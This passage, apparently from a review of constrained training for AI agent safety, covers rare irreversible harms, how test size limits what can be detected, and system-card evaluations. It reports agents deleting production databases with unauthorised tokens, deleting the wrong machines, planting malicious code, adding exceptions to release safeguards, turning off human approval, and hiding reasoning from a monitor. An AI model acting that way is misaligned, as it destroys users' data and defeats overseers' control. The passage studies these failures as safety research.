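Yang and colleagues also define the constrained problem that such a model would be used to solve. The agent should complete the largest possible share of authorized tasks while the share of trajectories that propose or carry out a forbidden side effect stays below a limit $\epsilon$. Because each trajectory has a cost of 0 or 1, the average cost is the share of harmful trajectories, and a very safe trajectory can't offset a harmful one as it can in Safe RLHF.

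They then addressed the problem without constrained training, using a separate 14-billion-parameter model, trained on corrected examples, to rewrite the agent's reasoning just before each action. Averaged over ten agents, this raised the completion of risky-looking allowed tasks by 18.2 percentage points and the blocking of routine-looking forbidden actions by 5.4. For GPT-5.5, completion rose from 28.7% to 57.8%. An untrained version of the rewriting model had already raised it to 46.7%, but let more forbidden actions through. With the trained version, blocking returned to 99.5%, though GPT-5.5's overall safety across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The method has no mechanism for keeping the share of forbidden side effects below a chosen $\epsilon$.

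Two robotics papers try to learn costs over time. *SafeDojo* (2026) introduces a world model that generates video of what would follow from a robot's next movements and predicts future safety costs from it. The robot's policy then trains under a constraint on those predictions, so the cost of a movement includes the damage it leads to later. *ShieldVLA* (2026) takes its safety scores from a vision-language model that grades camera images against a list of criteria. It uses these scores to train a critic that estimates which situations the robot can still get out of safely. The robot pursues its task in safe situations and concentrates on recovery near the limit of safety, instead of continually trading reward against cost. Across five benchmarks, this cut the total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

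Both methods go back to using a learned score, which may have undetected errors, so that the cost can account for future outcomes. In robotics, researchers can at least use a simulator to measure how often the predictions are wrong. They can do the same for software agents only if the state is real. In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, a language model makes up the results of each tool call, so the state is a model's output. A desktop agent like SCOPE works on actual files, so a program could search the disk before each deletion and record whether another copy existed.

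## Rare and irreversible harm

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a platform that rental businesses use to manage their operations. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway, which published its own account of the incident. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The agent decided that a deletion would help fix an unrelated problem, found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a delete command. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the task needed. A person who deleted a database on Railway's website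 had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command from a program took effect at once. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, although Railway later recovered the data.

Ordinary deployment scripts send Railway the same kind of command as the agent did, so its text did not show that it was an accident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent wrote afterwards, "I guessed instead of verifying," so the model could state the rule it had not followed.

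### Fewer accidents, worse accidents

One view is that more capable agents cause fewer but worse accidents. Because they make fewer mistakes, people give them more access and check them less, so the remaining mistakes do more damage.

Newer Claude models have failed less often on a test of destructive actions in production systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take severe actions that users had not intended.

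The evidence for the second half of this claim is mixed. In one risk report, Anthropic rates the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. In contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports less misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra than in the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers had both models continue 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI employees, and a monitoring model graded the misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 30% fewer flags than Sol at grades 1 and 2, and 53% fewer at grade 3 or above.

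This comparison gives both models the same tasks and access. It suggests that newer models don't have worse accidents in the same job, but it can't show what happens when people give them bigger jobs.

A limit on average cost handles this shift badly. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks. It has a cost of −1 on 9,999 of them, and on the other it destroys a database, which has a cost of 1,000. The average is about −0.9, so the agent meets a limit of zero. It would still meet the limit if destroying the database had a cost of 9,999. The next table compares this agent with one that makes 200 small mistakes, each with a cost of 10, and has a cost of −1 on every other task.

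| | Clumsy agent | Capable agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents in 10,000 tasks | 200, costing 10 each | 1, costing 1,000 |
| Average cost | −0.78 | −0.90 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 10.0 | 99.1 |

The capable agent ranks as safer on average. Both agents fail a tail constraint (CVaR) on the worst 1% with a limit of zero, but the capable one still ranks as slightly safer. The difference in severity appears only in the worst 0.1%. A limit on the share of harmful tasks does not account for severity and would favour the capable agent by 200 to 1.

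An agent that does 100 tasks a day, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster on each, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster within 100 days, however little harm its other tasks do.

### What a safety test can detect

A harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is absent from a test of 4,000 tasks with probability $0.9999^{4000}$, or 67%. A developer who ran such a test would see nothing wrong about two times in three. A clean result does rule out high rates. The highest rate still consistent with it, at 95% confidence, solves

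$$(1-p)^{4000} = 0.05,$$

which gives about 7.5 in 10,000. In general the bound is about three divided by the number of tasks, so showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks, and showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million.

OpenAI's simulation is large by these standards, and neither Astra nor Sol received a grade 4 flag, the grade for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. For each model, this rules out rates above about 1 in 18,000, provided that the tasks resemble real use and the monitor misses nothing. At grade 3 or above, Astra had 34 flags and Sol had 73, a gap too wide to be chance. With only 4,000 tasks, the expected counts would have been 2.5 and 5.4, and Astra would have had at least as many flags as Sol about one time in five.

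Rare harms also undermine HC-RLHF's final test, which assumes that the sample average is nearly normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues rely on large samples to make this approximation reasonable, but rarer harms require larger samples. Suppose the accident has a cost of 20,000 and a probability of 1 in 10,000, while every other task has a cost of −1. The true average is then about +1, above the limit of zero. In 67% of tests with 4,000 tasks, the accident never happens, so every cost is −1, the standard deviation is zero and the upper bound is −1. The test therefore passes the unsafe model about two times in three, although it is designed to do so at most one time in ten.

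The sample average here is −1 with no accident, 4 with one and 9 with two, so its distribution is nothing like a bell curve. The normal approximation becomes reasonable only when a test contains dozens of accidents, which requires several hundred thousand tasks.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't assume that costs follow a bell curve, but with costs between −1 and 20,000 it would take about 460 million tasks to bring its margin down to 1. Counting accidents directly takes far fewer. If the developer knows that every task without an accident has a cost of −1, about 46,000 tasks with no accident are enough to show, at HC-RLHF's 90% confidence, that the average cost is below zero. That is still more than ten times the size of the test above.

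### Why the multiplier reacts late

Safe RLHF raises its multiplier $\lambda$ after observed costs exceed the limit. For common harms, this delay only causes oscillation. A harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would occur about once every 78 batches of 128 tasks. If the accident has a cost of 1,000, the average cost is 6.8 in that batch and −1 in every other batch. Over 78 batches, the excess over the limit adds up to about −70, so $\lambda$ drifts toward zero, with a brief rise at each accident.

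Other update rules help only partly. RePO's multiplier never falls, so it would keep the increase from each accident, but it wouldn't rise until the first accident. The derivative term that Stooke and colleagues borrowed from control engineering raises $\lambda$ when cost is climbing toward the limit, but cost doesn't climb before a rare accident.

A large $\lambda$ wouldn't be enough, because the policy also needs examples of what to avoid. A run of 300 batches would contain about four accidents in 38,400 tasks. If the agent trained on real systems, it would destroy about four databases and learn very little from them.

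The simulated robots in Safety Gym and in the tests by Spoor and colleagues kept making unsafe moves throughout training. The algorithms therefore had thousands of violations to learn from, and none was a disaster. These experiments don't settle how constrained training handles rare and irreversible harms.

The simulator also restores everything before the next episode. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that real failures may damage an object or leave a robot unable to continue its plan. Training only on recorded data avoids accidents during learning, but Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that an agent trained this way may behave unpredictably when conditions differ even slightly from the recordings.

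Accidents outside the task have already affected how developers train language models. OpenAI imposed strict controls on training and evaluation after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident centered on difficult exercises from a hacking benchmark. OpenAI now monitors all training in which Astra-class models use tools, and can stop a run. On August 28, 2026, it restarted a large, paused reinforcement-learning run after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

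### Provoking accidents safely

A developer can deliberately include the situations that lead to rare accidents in training and testing. Suppose a dangerous situation arises in 1 task in 1,000, and the agent mishandles it one time in ten, for an overall rate of 1 in 10,000. If every training task contains the situation, a batch of 128 has about 13 failures instead of one every 78 batches, which gives enough data to adjust $\lambda$. Testing improves by the same factor of 1,000. A test of 4,000 such tasks with no failures would show that the agent mishandles the situation less than 7.5 times in 10,000, which corresponds to fewer than one accident per million ordinary tasks.

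OpenAI has trained a model in this way, though with a reward instead of a cost limit. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the agent worked during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the agent for leaving them alone. When users run the agent, it works by default in a sandbox that cuts off the network and confines edits to the current project. An agent that trains in a similar sandbox can make the mistake without destroying anyone's work.

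Tests that provoke failures cover only the situations somebody thought to build, and good behavior in one may not carry over to another. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. Astra never attacked that target, but GPT-5.6 Sol did 55.4% of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute also used hard hacking exercises, but with simulated internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. There, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as slipping harmful code into open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

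Simulated tools can also be inaccurate. In the OpenAI simulation, a language model supplied most of the tool results. A judge that had to pick the real trajectory from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where perfect imitation would give 50%. The imitation was good on average, but an accident may depend on one obscure detail. For example, a simulator built from Railway's website would have allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion, when the real interface allowed no time at all.

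The agent may also suspect that it is in a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned this in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Among tasks where neither model mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so stated suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. In the institute's result, suspicion may have had the opposite effect, with Astra attacking partly because it believed the targets were fake.

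### What training against destructive actions has achieved

OpenAI's three system cards from 2026 don't show steady progress. OpenAI relied partly on extra instructions to be careful for earlier models, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' data without such instructions. On a test that plants a user's changes in the agent's workspace, GPT-5.6 Sol preserved the changes 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Each model finished the task correctly without overwriting anything 44% of the time.

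In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and deleted working files. Some unsaved work may have been lost.

Astra's results were much better. OpenAI tested it in workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, both with and without a confirmation policy (instructions about when to ask the user for approval). The table shows how often the user had not authorised the outcome.

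| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra without the policy did better overall than Sol with it, so training evidently accounts for much of the gain, though the two models differ in more than their safety training. The instructions were enough to reduce Sol's destructive actions to zero. OpenAI warns that seeing no failures in its related tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere.

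In these cards, OpenAI describes worked examples, rewards for good conduct and penalties for unauthorised actions, but not a cost limit with a multiplier. The improvements are therefore evidence that training can reduce destructive actions, but not that constrained training works better than other training.

### Limits outside the model

Permissions, enforced confirmation and backups work regardless of how the agent was trained. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to every deletion, including those that programs request. It also offers tokens that give access to only one project, and a staging step that lets a person review changes before they take effect. With a narrower token, the agent in the PocketOS case could have made the same decision without being able to carry it out.

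These limits work only if the agent cannot bypass them. During a code freeze in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). The freeze was supposed to prevent any change, but it evidently did not block the agent's commands. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes how Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. The professor recovered them only because Dropbox kept old versions that Claude could not alter.

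People also switch the limits off. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that one user who reported deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol had turned on a mode that lets the model run directly on his computer. Asking for confirmation too often is also a problem, since a person who must approve 200 steps a day will probably stop reading them. OpenAI tests for unnecessary confirmation requests and treats them as a fault.

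Being able to undo an action also makes a cost limit easier to check. Suppose the 48-hour delay turns a lost database into a short outage, so the worst possible cost falls from 20,000 to 10. With 4,000 test tasks, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality drops from about 340 to 0.19. The accident is as rare as before, but missing it in the test no longer matters much.

### Whether a cost limit adds anything

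The argument that constrained training adds little starts from these external limits. If an action is truly unacceptable, a developer should make it impossible instead of penalizing it. Accidents that don't happen in training don't change the multiplier, and once a developer has built tasks that provoke them, an ordinary penalty may work just as well. OpenAI took roughly this approach. *Claude Code*, drawing on the same summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic urges users not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. This advice relies on where people use the model, not on its training.

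This argument is convincing for deleted data but weaker for harms that no backup can reverse, such as a leaked document or a payment to a stranger. An agent often needs permission to send messages and spend money, so a developer can't simply remove those permissions. Data leaks were the most frequent of the four outcomes in the table for Astra with the confirmation policy, at 4.5%. They are common enough in tests designed to provoke them for a multiplier to respond to.

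Agents can also weaken the external limits. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a safeguard allowed production releases only from the main branch. Astra added an exception to the release script and then tried to use it. In another task, it set up an automated helper and turned off the requirement that a person approve each action. Training has to make an agent leave such safeguards alone, at least where it has access to change them.

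Constrained training might help most with the lesser violations that come before a disaster. Before the PocketOS agent deleted anything, it used a token that nobody had given it for the task. Mild flags appeared in 13.62% of Astra's simulated tasks, so a test of 4,000 tasks would contain about 545 of them, enough to set a limit and check it. Separate limits for each type of violation would help. Astra had fewer flags than Sol for deception, leaks and cheating, but more for searching for credentials. Under a single penalty on the total, this would have counted as progress, whereas with a separate limit on credential searches, the multiplier for that limit would have risen.

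This would reduce disasters only if they usually begin with the kinds of violations the developer counts. OpenAI's flags come from a monitor that reads the model's private reasoning, so a cost based on that monitor would reward a model for leaving incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that its training puts no significant direct pressure on that reasoning, and Astra already reveals less there than earlier models did. A program that counts each use of a credential the user never granted would avoid this problem because it checks the action itself.
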